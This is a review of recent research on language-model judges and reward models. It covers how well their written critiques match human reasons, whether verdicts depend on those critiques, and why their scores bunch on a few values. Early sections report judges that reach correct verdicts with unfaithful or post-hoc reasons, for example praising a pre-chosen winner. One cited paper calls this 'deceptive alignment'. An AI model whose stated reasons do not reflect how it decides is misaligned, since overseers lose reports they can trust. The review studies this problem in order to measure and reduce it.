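A single F1 score over "main arguments" depends on what the checking model counts as a main argument. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison stricter. It uses GPT-5 to split each annotator's explanation into separate points, dropping vague ones, and keeps pairs with three to seven points. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance, and a language model grades how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1. Each reason may count towards only one point,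 so a judge can't cover everything with a single broad remark. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the share of the human points that the judge's reasons recover.

In one case, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response. o3 noted that the other response exceeded the limit and never named the game, and its critique matched three of the four points that people had made. o3-mini's critique matched none of them. It praised the better response for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without checking the length. The two models had similar accuracy overall, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best models tested recovered only about 40% of the human points.

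Wang and colleagues show that models can give poor reasons for correct verdicts, and they call this "deceptive alignment". That term usually refers to a model that behaves well in order to hide other aims, but what they found doesn't require a hidden aim.

For training, they multiply two quantities:

reward = average precision of the reasons × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come earlier in the judge's list. Suppose the annotator made four points and the judge's list matches two of them. If the matches are in first and third place, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If they are in third and fifth place, it is (1/3 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.18. Because the formula multiplies the verdict's score by the average precision, a right verdict with no matching reasons gets 0, the same as a wrong verdict, whereas RM-NLHF would give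 it 1.

Verdict-only training made the reasons worse. Rationale consistency on HelpSteer3 fell from 25.1% to 21.1% with verdict-only training, but rose from 25.1% to 37.2% with the combined reward. The two judges' verdicts improved almost identically on the training data. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62% under verdict-only training and fell to almost zero under the combined reward. This pattern would fit a judge that picks a winner first and then writes praise for it.

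A judge trained to match the points humans make will, as expected, match more of them, so the results on unfamiliar material are a better test. On creative writing judged by other annotators, rationale consistency was 23.9% at the start, 16.8% after verdict-only training and 25.3% after combined training. The combined reward improved only slightly on the starting figure, and its benefit here was mainly to avoid the drop seen after verdict-only training.

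The combined reward also improved the judge's verdicts. A 30-billion-parameter judge scored 87.1% on RM-Bench with the combined reward and 84.9% without it. On JudgeBench, which has harder reasoning problems, it scored 82.0% with the combined reward and 75.7% without it. The researchers also trained a policy with each judge. On creative-writing prompts, the policy trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1%, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On difficult general prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping margins of error.

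### EnGRICH: feedback on which points are missing

RM-NLHF and the combined reward both reduce a human critique to one number. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept more of the detail. Their training set has 60,000 pairs, of which 12,000 come with human critiques. A helper called MetaCritic learns from those 12,000 to write up to five points that a good critique of a particular pair should make, such as that Response B's multiplication is wrong. It then labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the critique's score is

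q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches two of four points and omits the other two scores 4/6, or 0.67. If it gets one of those two wrong instead of omitting it, the score falls to 4/7, or 0.57. The judge receives a reward of 1 + 0.5q for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

MetaCritic's labels also help when the judge chooses the wrong response in all eight attempts at a pair, which gives GRPO no training signal. Li and colleagues pick one attempt, show the judge which points it missed or got wrong, and let it try again. If the new verdict is right, the new attempt replaces the old one. Unlike DeepSeek's hinted sampling, this method doesn't show the judge the correct answer, though a point such as "Response B's multiplication is wrong" gives a strong clue.

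To measure critique quality, Li and colleagues split the judge's own critiques into atomic claims, each making one evaluative point. GPT-5.5 does this from the critique alone, without seeing the human critique, the right answer or the judge's name. It must quote the words behind each claim and may not correct mistakes, add evidence or leave out weak claims. Vague praise and repetition therefore stay in the list and count against the judge. GPT-5.5 then grades every pairing of a claim with a human point as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and software finds the best one-to-one matching. If the matched grades add up to M, with a claims and h human points, then

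F1 = 2M / (a + h)

With five claims, four human points and M = 2, the score is 4/9, or about 0.44. The researchers average this score only over pairs that every compared judge got right, so a judge can't raise its average just by choosing correctly more often.

With Gemma 3 at 12 billion parameters, the reward for matching points raised EnGRICH's score on this measure from 15.0% to 19.4%. It also reduced the share of right verdicts with an unreliable critique from 25.8% to 17.1%. The improved critiques still had little overlap with what people wrote.

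Li and colleagues also re-ran the two earlier methods, with less encouraging results. The figures are average accuracies in per cent over seven test sets:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdict only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reason matching (Wang and colleagues) | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

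Both earlier methods score within a point of verdict-only training. The test is somewhat unfair to reason matching, which needs human critiques and so had only 12,000 pairs to learn from, but RM-NLHF was not limited in this way. These results weaken the case that a critique reward reliably improves verdicts, although researchers rarely tune a rival's method as carefully as their own.

EnGRICH's gain may not come entirely from human critiques either. When the researchers stopped updating how MetaCritic writes points after its initial training, the Gemma judge's average fell to 66.7%, slightly below verdict-only training. On the 48,000 pairs without human critiques, the later updates reward MetaCritic for points that give higher scores to critiques with correct verdicts. Much of the useful signal therefore seems to come from the verdicts, which MetaCritic turns into more detailed feedback.

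### Checking each criterion separately

In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge, STEP-GRM, without using human critiques, which are scarce, as a reward. STEP-GRM writes criteria for comparing two responses, A and B, decides for each criterion whether A wins, B wins or they tie, and then gives an overall verdict. A judge that has already chosen A can simply mark A as the winner on every criterion.

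To catch this, they trained a second model, called a probe, on evaluations written by a much larger model. The probe is given the request, the two responses and one criterion, but not the other criteria or the judge's overall verdict, so it can't copy them. The judge's reward includes the share of its criteria on which it agrees with the probe. The judge receives this part of the reward even when its overall verdict is wrong, unlike in the other three methods. A separate part of the training teaches the judge to choose better criteria, by increasing the probability of text that the judge rates as more likely when it is given a good reference list of criteria.

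Chen and colleagues checked the results against human feedback from HelpSteer3. "Criteria match" below is how closely the judge's criteria correspond to the points people raised, and "criterion accuracy" is how often the judge's decision on a matching criterion is right. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Overall verdict | Criteria match | Criterion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
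| Then verdict-only reward | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Then full STEP-GRM training | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |

As in the study by Wang and colleagues, rewarding the verdict alone improved the verdicts but made the reasoning behind them worse. The two groups found this using different measures and different ways of training the critique, so it is the best-supported finding in the four studies. Training the critique as well improved the verdicts less than it improved the reasoning. STEP-GRM's 4-billion-parameter version averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench together, against 78.3% for verdict-only training.

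### Scalar and generative models by size

If critiques carry useful reasoning, models that write them should beat models that don't. For small models, the comparison in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found the opposite. The figures are averages over its seven test sets, in per cent:

| Model | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 32 billion (scalar: 70 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Best scalar model | 68.7 | 71.8 |
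| RM-NLHF | 63.4 | 73.0 |
| RRM | 59.0 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1 | 57.6 | 70.4 |
| Starting model, with no reward training | 52.1 | 66.7 |

The best small scalar model scores higher than every small generative one, but RM-NLHF at 32 billion parameters scores higher than a scalar model more than twice its size. The researchers conclude that generative models gain more from size. However, before any reward training, the larger starting model was 14.6 points better than the smaller one (bottom row), and training narrowed that gap. The two scalar models also come from different developers, so the 3.1-point difference between them is not due to size alone.

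Scalar models do not always lead at 8 billion parameters either. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, STEP-GRM averaged 81.5% at that size, and ArmoRM, a scalar model, averaged 79.1%. ArmoRM scored higher on RewardBench (90.4% to 87.2%) but much lower on RM-Bench (67.7% to 75.7%). However, STEP-GRM starts from a newer language model.

### LatentGRM: most of the reasoning without the words

A judge might reason in steps without writing them out. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentGRM, which replaces the written evaluation with a short sequence of internal states. A language model normally picks one token and uses it as its next input. LatentGRM instead feeds back a weighted mixture of its ten most likely tokens, so one step can carry more information than a word. It learned by compressing written evaluations into these states, with about eight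 tokens to each. It receives a list of criteria with each pair of responses and writes only the verdict.

Yuan and colleagues compared LatentGRM with Rubric-RM, which started from the same model and trained on the same data but writes its evaluation in full. With five votes per pair, LatentGRM averaged 67.8% over eight test sets at 4 billion parameters, against 67.0% for Rubric-RM. At 8 billion the figures were 69.0% and 68.1%. Nearly all of the lead at 4 billion comes from one test set, Focus, and the two are level on the other seven. LatentGRM took about 70 steps where Rubric-RM wrote about 660 tokens, and finished six to seven times faster.

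They also trained a judge that gives its verdict immediately, with no evaluation of any kind. The averages below are for the 8-billion-parameter judges on four of the test sets, in per cent:

| Judge | One vote | Five votes |
|---|---|---|
| Written evaluation (Rubric-RM) | 67.4 | 72.1 |
| Internal states (LatentGRM) | 70.4 | 73.5 |
| No evaluation | 69.8 | 71.8 |

The judge that wrote an evaluation did worst with one vote, and only slightly better than the immediate verdict with several. On RewardBench's hard chat pairs, however, the immediate verdict scored 67.4% with five votes, compared with 70.5% for written evaluation and 73.0% for reasoning in internal states. Intermediate reasoning seems to help on difficult pairs, even when it isn't written out. These judges learned to write by imitation, so the result may not hold for judges trained with a reward for their critiques.

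Without the text, a developer has no critique to read. Yuan and colleagues trained a separate model to turn the internal states back into a written evaluation. It recovered every outcome in 94% of the records where each criterion had a clear outcome. That result applies only to states made by compressing existing evaluations. When LatentGRM judges on its own, there is no original text to check the reconstruction against.

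### Testing whether the verdict depends on the critique

A critique can be sound without influencing the verdict. A judge might choose a response while reading, then write the reasons a person would give. This judge would score well on every measure of critique quality above, because they all compare the critique with human reasons or with another model's decisions.

To test whether the critique influences the score, a researcher has to change the critique and keep everything else the same. For example, the bread answer scored 7 with a critique noting that its reason for avoiding the fridge was wrong. The researcher deletes that remark, leaves the answer unchanged and has the model continue to the score. If the score depends on the critique, it should rise. Adding a serious invented fault to the critique should lower the score, and rewording the critique without changing its meaning should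 leave the score the same. If the model gives a 7 every time, it is basing the score on the answer alone.

The main experiments in the four studies of critique training do not include this test. However, when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted them, which shows that a verdict can fail to follow from its reasons. STEP-GRM's probe checks whether each criterion's outcome is right, but the model still writes the overall verdict itself, and that verdict need not follow from those outcomes. E-GenRM calculates its total from the scores on each criterion, but each of those scores may still be independent of the reason written beside it.

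Yuan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on LatentGRM's internal states. They took 398 pairs of responses and changed one criterion for each pair to favour a particular response. For a question about who created Superman, for example, they replaced a criterion for brevity with one for rich detail, which favours the longer answer. They had LatentGRM judge the pairs under the changed criteria and saved its internal states. Then they restored the original criteria, inserted the saved states and measured the verdict.

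The verdict moved towards the favoured response by an average of 2.75 in log-odds, which would raise the probability of choosing that response from 50% to about 94%. States saved after only a rewording of the criterion had a much smaller effect. LatentGRM's verdict therefore depends on the reasoning before it, at least when that reasoning takes the form of internal states.

The same experiment should be easier on written critiques, since a researcher can edit text directly. To test a numeric score, the researcher would also need to vary how serious the fault is. All five studies trained judges to pick the better of two responses, so they don't show whether a minor fault in a critique lowers the score by one point and a major one lowers it by four.

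## Why model judges give the same few scores

Many model judges give most responses the same one or two scores, whatever the quality. This is called score compression, or score saturation when the scores cluster near the top of the scale. It prevents a judge from taking off one point for a minor fault and four for a major one, which requires using most of the scale.

### Base models and their tuned versions

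A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers then tune it, first on instructions paired with good replies, then usually on people's preferences between replies. Earlier research had found that tuning makes a model's output less varied. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it also makes the model's scores less varied.

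Researchers tested four open models, Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen2, each in a base and a tuned version. The models used a scale from 0 to 9 to score translations in seven language pairs, grammar corrections in English and Japanese, and the difficulty of single words in nine languages. People had already scored the same items. Each model scored each item ten times, and they averaged the ten scores.

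Their measure of bunching is kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (score − mean)⁴ / (average of (score − mean)²)² − 3

A normal distribution gets 0. The fourth power makes a few distant scores count for a lot, so kurtosis is high when nearly all the scores sit together and a handful lie far off by comparison. Some invented sets of 100 scores give these values:

| Scores | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Ten of each value from 0 to 9 | −1.2 |
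| 80 eights, ten 7s, ten 9s | 2 |
| 98 eights, one 7, one 9 | 47 |
| 50 sevens, 50 eights | −2 |

Sato and colleagues chose kurtosis over variance because kurtosis responds to crowding around one value rather than to narrowness in general. It therefore misses some kinds of bunching. A judge that uses only two of its ten scores, giving 7s and 8s equally often, has the lowest possible kurtosis.

For translations from English into German, where the human scores had a kurtosis of 1.48, the results were:

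| Model | Kurtosis, base | Kurtosis, tuned | Correlation with people, base | Correlation with people, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.27 | 128.17 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Mistral | 0.41 | 52.92 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 | 2.53 | 21.05 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Qwen2 | 0.53 | 4.21 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

(The paper also prints 21.05 for the tuned Qwen2 in one place. That is Llama's figure, so it is probably a copying error.)

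The tuned Gemma hardly distinguished between translations. A judge would get a kurtosis near 128 if it gave about 992 of the 1,000 translations the same score and the rest a point more or less. In most language pairs the tuned models' scores clustered around 8, even though the human scores had a different distribution for each pair. The exceptions were translations from Nepali and Sinhala, languages that Sato and colleagues suggest are rare in the tuning data.

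In translation, tuning raised kurtosis in only 15 of the 28 combinations of model and language pair: all seven for Gemma, five for Mistral, two for Llama and one for Qwen. It did so more consistently for grammar, in all 12 combinations, and for word difficulty, in 30 of 36.

The study is good evidence that tuned models bunch their scores, but the base models' low kurtosis is much weaker evidence that they used the scale properly. Sato and colleagues suspect that base models follow the scoring instruction so poorly that their numbers are partly random. Random digits from 0 to 9, averaged ten at a time, have a kurtosis of about −0.1, which is close to many of the base models' figures.

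Judges whose scores bunched more tended to agree less with people. The correlation between the kurtosis of a judge's scores and its agreement with people was −0.60 in both translation and grammar. Some of this may be due to the texts, because the tuned models bunched most on English–German, which was also harder for every base model to judge. The base versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen bunched little, but each reached a correlation with people of only 0.33 for English–German, compared with 0.49 to 0.74 for Romanian–English.

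The tuned models still usually judged better than their base versions, agreeing more closely with people in 24 of the 28 translation combinations and 8 of the 12 for grammar. All four translation exceptions involved Gemma. Correlation doesn't depend on how wide a range the scores cover, so a judge whose averages run only from 7.6 to 8.2 can still put translations in a sensible order. Sato and colleagues propose using kurtosis to choose a judge when there are no human scores to check against. That could only work among tuned models, because kurtosis would often favor base models even though they judge worse.

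### When the judge writes a critique first

These were small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024. The researchers also told the models not to give any explanation and cut the output off after five tokens, so the study doesn't show how writing a critique affects the bunching of scores.

Wang, Zhang and Choi measured how probabilities narrow after a brief explanation within a single judgement. A judge could be certain that one response deserves a 4 and equally certain that another deserves a 9, so its scores could still be well spread. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) took the explanation away from several judges and found that weaker ones became much less consistent on hard comparisons, while a few of the strongest held steady or improved. This doesn't show whether explanations make judges give the same few scores either, because a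 judge that always gives an 8 is perfectly consistent.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from mathematics. Four open models judged solutions to research-level problems, and about half of the solutions were wrong. Each judge wrote a summary and a detailed analysis, then scored the solution from 1 to 10 using a rubric that described what the scores meant. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B used much of the scale. Scores from Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B clustered near 10, especially those from the larger model.

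The amount of reasoning doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3-235B saturated even though it wrote about 12,200 tokens per judgement, compared with about 2,900 for GPT-OSS-120B, which didn't. Model family is also an unreliable basis for choosing a judge. Qwen2's scores bunched least of the four tuned models on English–German, while Qwen3's bunched most here, although the tasks and model sizes differ.

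Saturation harmed the ranking less than one might expect. Son and colleagues averaged 64 judgements per solution and measured how often a correct solution outscored a wrong one, counting ties as half. The rate was 69.5% for Qwen3-235B and 71.4% for GPT-OSS-120B. A single judgement would more often have given both solutions a 10, but averages such as 9.6 and 9.8 can still put them in the right order.

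*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports similar crowding of scores for ordinary prompts. Its judges used versions of a template from Prometheus that normally asks for written feedback before the score. On a 1–10 scale, responses that people or models preferred often scored above 8, and the rejected ones scored only slightly lower. On a 1–5 scale, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in 50.1% of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B did so in 16.9%.

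So writing a critique does not prevent scores from bunching, and it is still unclear whether it reduces or increases the bunching. A direct test would be to have one judge score the same responses with and without a critique, and then compare the two histograms.

### Narrow output and favourite numbers

Sato and colleagues attribute the repeated scores to tuning, which they think narrows a model's output in general. Their comparison supports this, with the reservation about random base models. But it doesn't show which part of tuning is responsible, because the models' developers have not disclosed all their methods and data. Tuning alone also can't explain why GPT-OSS and Qwen3, both heavily tuned, behaved so differently with the same prompt.

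Models may also favour certain numbers before they have read anything, perhaps because "8 out of 10" is common in the text they learn from. Sato and colleagues did not count numbers in training text, but their base models had learned from such text too, and those models' scores did not cluster at 8. This is evidence against frequency in training text as the main cause, though noise in the scores could have hidden a mild preference.

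*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured models' preferences for particular numbers directly, by asking five tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for random numbers and recording the probability of each digit. Llama-3.1-8B and Prometheus preferred the highest number available, Gemma-2-9B preferred the lowest and the highest, and Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B tended towards 1. The preferences shifted with the range of numbers and when a description of a scoring task came first.

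Number preference predicted scores poorly in one important case. When the same models scored the helpfulness of chat responses from 0 to 4, all except Prometheus gave mostly 3s, while people gave 4s most often. The models seldom chose 3 as a random number, so their tendency to give it here must have come from the task. The prompt described a 3 as "helpful" but possibly not comprehensive, and a 4 as answering the request "perfectly and comprehensively", a standard that a cautious judge may rarely consider met.

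### Points without a description

That wording suggests a different cause. A judge given descriptions of a 1, a 4 and a 7, but not of a 5, may have no reason to write 5. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed counts that show this happening. In that study, Prometheus-2-7B wrote feedback on 6,312 summaries and then scored each from 1 to 7. The rubric described only 1 (terrible), 4 (okay) and 7 (excellent), and included an instruction to interpolate the other scores.

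| Score | Judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,702 | 231 |
| 2 | 38 | 363 |
| 3 | 2 | 652 |
| 4 | 4,064 | 1,112 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,182 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,215 |
| 7 | 506 | 1,557 |

Only three scores on the judge's seven-point scale had descriptions, and the judge gave one of those three to 99.4% of the summaries. It never gave a 5 or a 6, which people gave to 38% of the summaries.

The same judge also scored 1,038 chat responses for helpfulness, using a rubric that described all five points. It gave the five scores, from lowest to highest, 9%, 1%, 19%, 46% and 25% of the time. Its regular use of four scores fits the idea that descriptions matter, but the task differed as well as the rubric, and the judge rarely gave the second-lowest score even though the rubric described it. Qwen3 is a stronger counterexample, because its scores clustered near 10 even though its rubric described the whole scale.

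Judges may also give the same few scores because they have nothing to compare a response with. *Reference-Free Rating* attributes its high scores to judges seeing each response alone, which makes most responses seem good. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) has an extreme example. GPT-4o scored forecasters' written reasoning for 60 patterns, such as a mismatch between the forecast and the reasons for it. It normally scored all 60 patterns together, but when it scored each one alone, it gave 497 of 500 texts a 2 for that mismatch. The paper singles out this pattern as one of three with especially odd scores, so the example doesn't show how common the problem is.

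### Leniency, severity and the errors of human raters

Psychologists and examiners studied similar faults in people long before language models could grade. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) lists the classic ones. Lenient raters score too high, and severe ones too low. Raters with a central tendency avoid the ends of the scale. Raters who show a halo effect let a general impression influence their scores for separate qualities, and raters who drift change their standards over time.

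Model judges have a reputation for leniency, but the evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) found that four of five recent judges were lenient, all but GPT-5.4. Its rubric mostly listed errors, so a judge that overlooked them could seem lenient. Sunkavalli found mostly harsh scoring when twelve models graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven models were harsher than the human graders, by up to 189 points, and one was more generous, by 30. On four sets of English essays, every judge tested was harsher than the trained human raters.

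Model judges are therefore not lenient in general, and leniency compresses scores only when it pushes them against the top of the scale. Otherwise, adding two points to every score leaves the gaps unchanged. If four responses deserve 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 10 and the judge scores three points too high, it gives 9, 10, 10 and 10. This may partly explain the scores from Qwen3, which certainly scored wrong solutions too high, but it can't explain scores that cluster in the middle or just below the top.

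Central tendency, the avoidance of extreme scores, compresses the range of scores a judge gives. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026), a study of clinical scoring, cites earlier reports of this in model judges. An essay-grading result in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gives a sense of the size of the effect. When the human label rose by one point, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points on average. Noise in a single human rater's scores would not account for increases that small.

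Comparing a judge with one set of human scores can make the judge's scores look compressed when they aren't, because human scores contain errors. An essay with a very low human score is often one that the grader happened to mark too harshly, so a second grader, human or model, will tend to score it higher. The opposite happens at the top. In Sunkavalli's Brazilian data, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human graders and the strongest fifth 216 points below them, and some unknown part of those gaps comes from this statistical effect.

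The English essays each had two human scores, so Sunkavalli could sort the essays by one rater's scores and compare the judges with the other rater. All 11 judges still compressed their scores in two of the four essay sets. A third set showed no compression, and the pattern reversed in the fourth, which consisted of long narratives. There, relative to the second rater's scores, the judges' scores were higher for strong essays than for weak ones. Compression therefore depends on the task and its rubric as well as on the judge.

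A human examiner may stay near the middle of the scale for fear of being badly wrong, and a judge that learns from NVIDIA's closeness reward has a similar incentive. But the comparison with people has limits. A pile-up at 8 on a scale from 0 to 9 is restriction of range, psychologists' broader term for crowding anywhere on the scale, rather than central tendency or plain leniency. Severity also varies more among model judges. The two trained people who marked each set of English essays differed in average severity by about 1% of the score range, while the harshest and mildest model judges differed by 15% to 33%.

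### Remedies that change the distribution

A correction that uses only the printed score can't separate ties, because any formula turns two 8s into the same number. Sunkavalli fitted corrections on 100 human-scored essays and tested them on other essays. Subtracting each judge's average error reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160, and also rescaling the scores reduced it to 154. The remaining error came from disagreements about particular essays, which no adjustment of the scale could fix.

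Token probabilities, repeated samples and the critique itself all contain more information than the printed score. The simplest way to use repeated samples is to raise the temperature so that they differ more. Sato and colleagues tried four settings from 0.4 to 1.3 with the tuned models. Higher temperatures reduced kurtosis, especially for the models that bunched most. But agreement with people was best at the default settings, 1.0 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other three, so raising the temperature above the default spread the scores without making them more accurate.

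Their second remedy, distribution calibration, gives less weight to scores the judge overuses:

weight of score y = (share of y among human scores) / (share of y among the judge's scores)

Suppose 70% of a judge's scores are 8s, while people give 8s only 20% of the time. Each 8 then has a weight of 0.29. If 6s make up 5% of the judge's scores and 15% of people's, each 6 has a weight of 3. A translation that got nine 8s and one 6 now averages 6.9 instead of 7.8. But a translation that got ten 8s still averages 8 whatever the weights, so the method can't help when all of a translation's scores are the same.

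On English–German translations, calibration lowered every model's kurtosis. Agreement with people rose for Llama, from 0.347 to 0.380, barely changed for Qwen and Gemma, and fell for Mistral, from 0.198 to 0.147. On English grammar, agreement rose for Mistral (0.250 to 0.297) and nearly disappeared for Llama (0.180 to 0.021). A lone 6 among nine 8s may reflect a real flaw or just noise, and calibration amplifies it either way.

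Sato and colleagues had the most success when they changed the range of scores in the prompt. For Gemma on English–German, a range of 1–100 raised the correlation from 0.08 to 0.14, still far below the 0.33 of its base version. On English grammar, a range of 1–5 raised it from 0.25 to 0.33 for Mistral and from 0.18 to 0.25 for Llama, but lowered it from 0.37 to 0.35 for Qwen. They call the remedy heuristic because the best range varied with the model and the task, and finding it requires human scores.

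### Subtracting a preference for certain numbers

Asato and colleagues turned their random-number test into a correction. A model with no favourites would choose each of the five numbers from 0 to 4 with a probability of 20%. The method makes a score less likely if the model overuses it as a random number, and more likely if the model neglects it:

corrected P(y) ∝ P(y) × (uniform probability / probability of y as a random number)^λ

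The researchers choose λ, the strength of the correction, with the help of some human scores, and the final score is the probability-weighted average. In one version, a description of the scoring task precedes the request for a random number. The table gives the average rank correlation with human scores for the five models, multiplied by 100:

| Task | No correction | With correction, task described |
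|---|---|---|
| Coherence of summaries | 34.4 | 38.0 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 61.9 | 71.5 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 56.3 | 61.7 |
| Helpfulness of responses | 13.0 | 13.8 |

Much of the gain comes from one weak judge, Llama, which rose from 7.5 to 47.0 on sentence similarity while the other four models gained about two points on average. An older method, which measures a judge's bias by giving it an empty input such as "N/A", did slightly better on relatedness (62.8) and helpfulness (15.6).

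On helpfulness, the task closest to a reward model's work, the correction could even move scores in the wrong direction. For example, a judge might put 60% on 3 and 40% on 4 when scoring, but only 10% on 3 and 40% on 4 when choosing random numbers. With λ at 1, the correction raises the probability of a score of 3 to 86%. Asato and colleagues saw this effect in their data. The models rarely chose 3 as a random number, so the correction pushed their scores further towards it.

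The judges in these tests gave scores without writing a critique. If a critique had already concentrated the probability on a few scores, reweighting would change little unless the correction was very strong.

### Fitting a regression to the critique

Sahoo and colleagues leave the judge as it is and learn a better score from what it writes. They turn the critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and fit a linear regression to human scores:

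new score = weights · (critique embedding, judge's score) + constant

Fitting the regression takes a small fraction of the computing time of fine-tuning the judge, and using it adds about a quarter to the time the judge needs to write a critique. For the summaries, 859 human scores were enough to fit it, and for helpfulness, about 2,000 were enough. The table compares the average squared error for Prometheus with and without the regression. The last line shows the error from always giving the average human score, calculated from the published counts of human scores.

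| Method | Summaries: error | Summaries: correlation | Helpfulness: error | Helpfulness: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | 6.35 | 0.32 | 2.23 | 0.20 |
| Prometheus with regression | 2.63 | 0.32 | 1.43 | 0.30 |
| Always the human average | 2.87 | none | 1.56 | none |

The error on summaries fell by more than half, but giving every summary a score of about 5 would have achieved most of that reduction, and the correlation with human scores didn't improve. For helpfulness, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.30, so those critiques held some information that the printed scores had lost.

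The regression doesn't fix bunching and may add to it. After rounding to whole numbers, 68% of its scores for the summaries were 5, a larger share than any single score had before the regression. This happens because least squares predicts a score close to the average when the critique gives little information about the human score. The unrounded scores differ, so exact ties should be rare.

A version that learns from comparisons suits a reward model better. It learns to predict which response is better from the difference between the two critiques' embeddings, much like Critique-out-Loud with the language model frozen. On pairs in which one response is fluent but seriously flawed, it picked the right response 78.3% of the time with Prometheus as the judge, compared with 64.8% for Prometheus's own scores. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 80.0%. On a second dataset,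 where GPT-4 had ranked the responses, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 71.1% with Prometheus but fell from 64.2% to 63.5% with Llama.

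## How the choice of scale changes the scores

Sato and colleagues had some success in reducing bunched scores by changing the range in the prompt, so the scale can evidently affect the judgement itself. Other researchers have tested this directly by having the same judge score the same responses on several scales.

### Thirteen scales for the same answers

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 scales that differ in width, step size, starting point, symmetry around zero and the placement of their limits. It calls the combination of these properties a "numerical scoring topology". The scales include ordinary ones such as 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, and unusual ones such as −5 to 2 and 0.74 to 1.48.

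In the main experiment, GPT-5-mini answered benchmark questions and then scored its own answers on every scale. The prompt asked it to judge correctness, completeness and quality, and to return one number with no explanation. The researchers then put all the scores on a common scale:

rescaled score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A 4 on the 0–5 scale and an 8 on the 0–10 scale both become 80 when rescaled to 0–100. If the judge's assessment of each answer stayed the same and only the units changed, the rescaled scores would be nearly equal. Some difference would remain because whole numbers on the 0–5 scale are 20 points apart after rescaling, so rounding to the nearest one can move a score by up to 10 points.

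Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0–5 result by more than 10 points, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Average scores also changed with the scale. On the open-ended requests in Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini gave its own answers an average of 97.4 on the 0–5 scale, 93.3 on 0–10 and 89.9 on 0.74–1.48.

These high averages limit what the experiment can show. On the 0–5 scale, the judge gave full marks to 78.9% of its own answers, and a score of 100 can only go down. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether the judge still gives full marks when the maximum changes.

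Kim and colleagues found larger effects on tasks that call for judgement. On four such benchmarks, an average of 19.9% of scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 11.8% on four benchmarks with checkable answers. The grouping is debatable because it counts IFEval as a judgement task, although IFEval tests explicit instructions that a program can check. IFEval also had the largest share of scores that moved by more than 10 points (26.0%). Moving it to the checkable group would change the averages to 17.9% for judgement tasks and 14.6% for checkable ones.

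### When the top of the scale is not a round number

Some very narrow ranges had much larger effects. This time the researchers compared each score with the judge's score on the 0–100 scale:

| Range | Most common score | That score rescaled | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0–7.0 | 7.0 | 100 | 16.0% |
| 6.2–7.2 | 7.0 | 80 | 81.5% |
| 3.7–4.7 | 4.6 | 90 | 59.2% |
| 1.3–2.04 | 2.04 | 100 | 12.1% |

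On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, which is close to the maximum and rounder than 7.2. Because the range is only one point wide, the missing 0.2 lowers the score by 20 points out of 100. On a range from 0 to 7.2, the same 7.0 would become 97. A non-round maximum therefore lowers scores substantially only when the judge scores below it and the range is narrow. On the range from 1.3 to 2.04, the judge mostly gave the exact maximum, and the 2.0s it sometimes gave instead still became 95.

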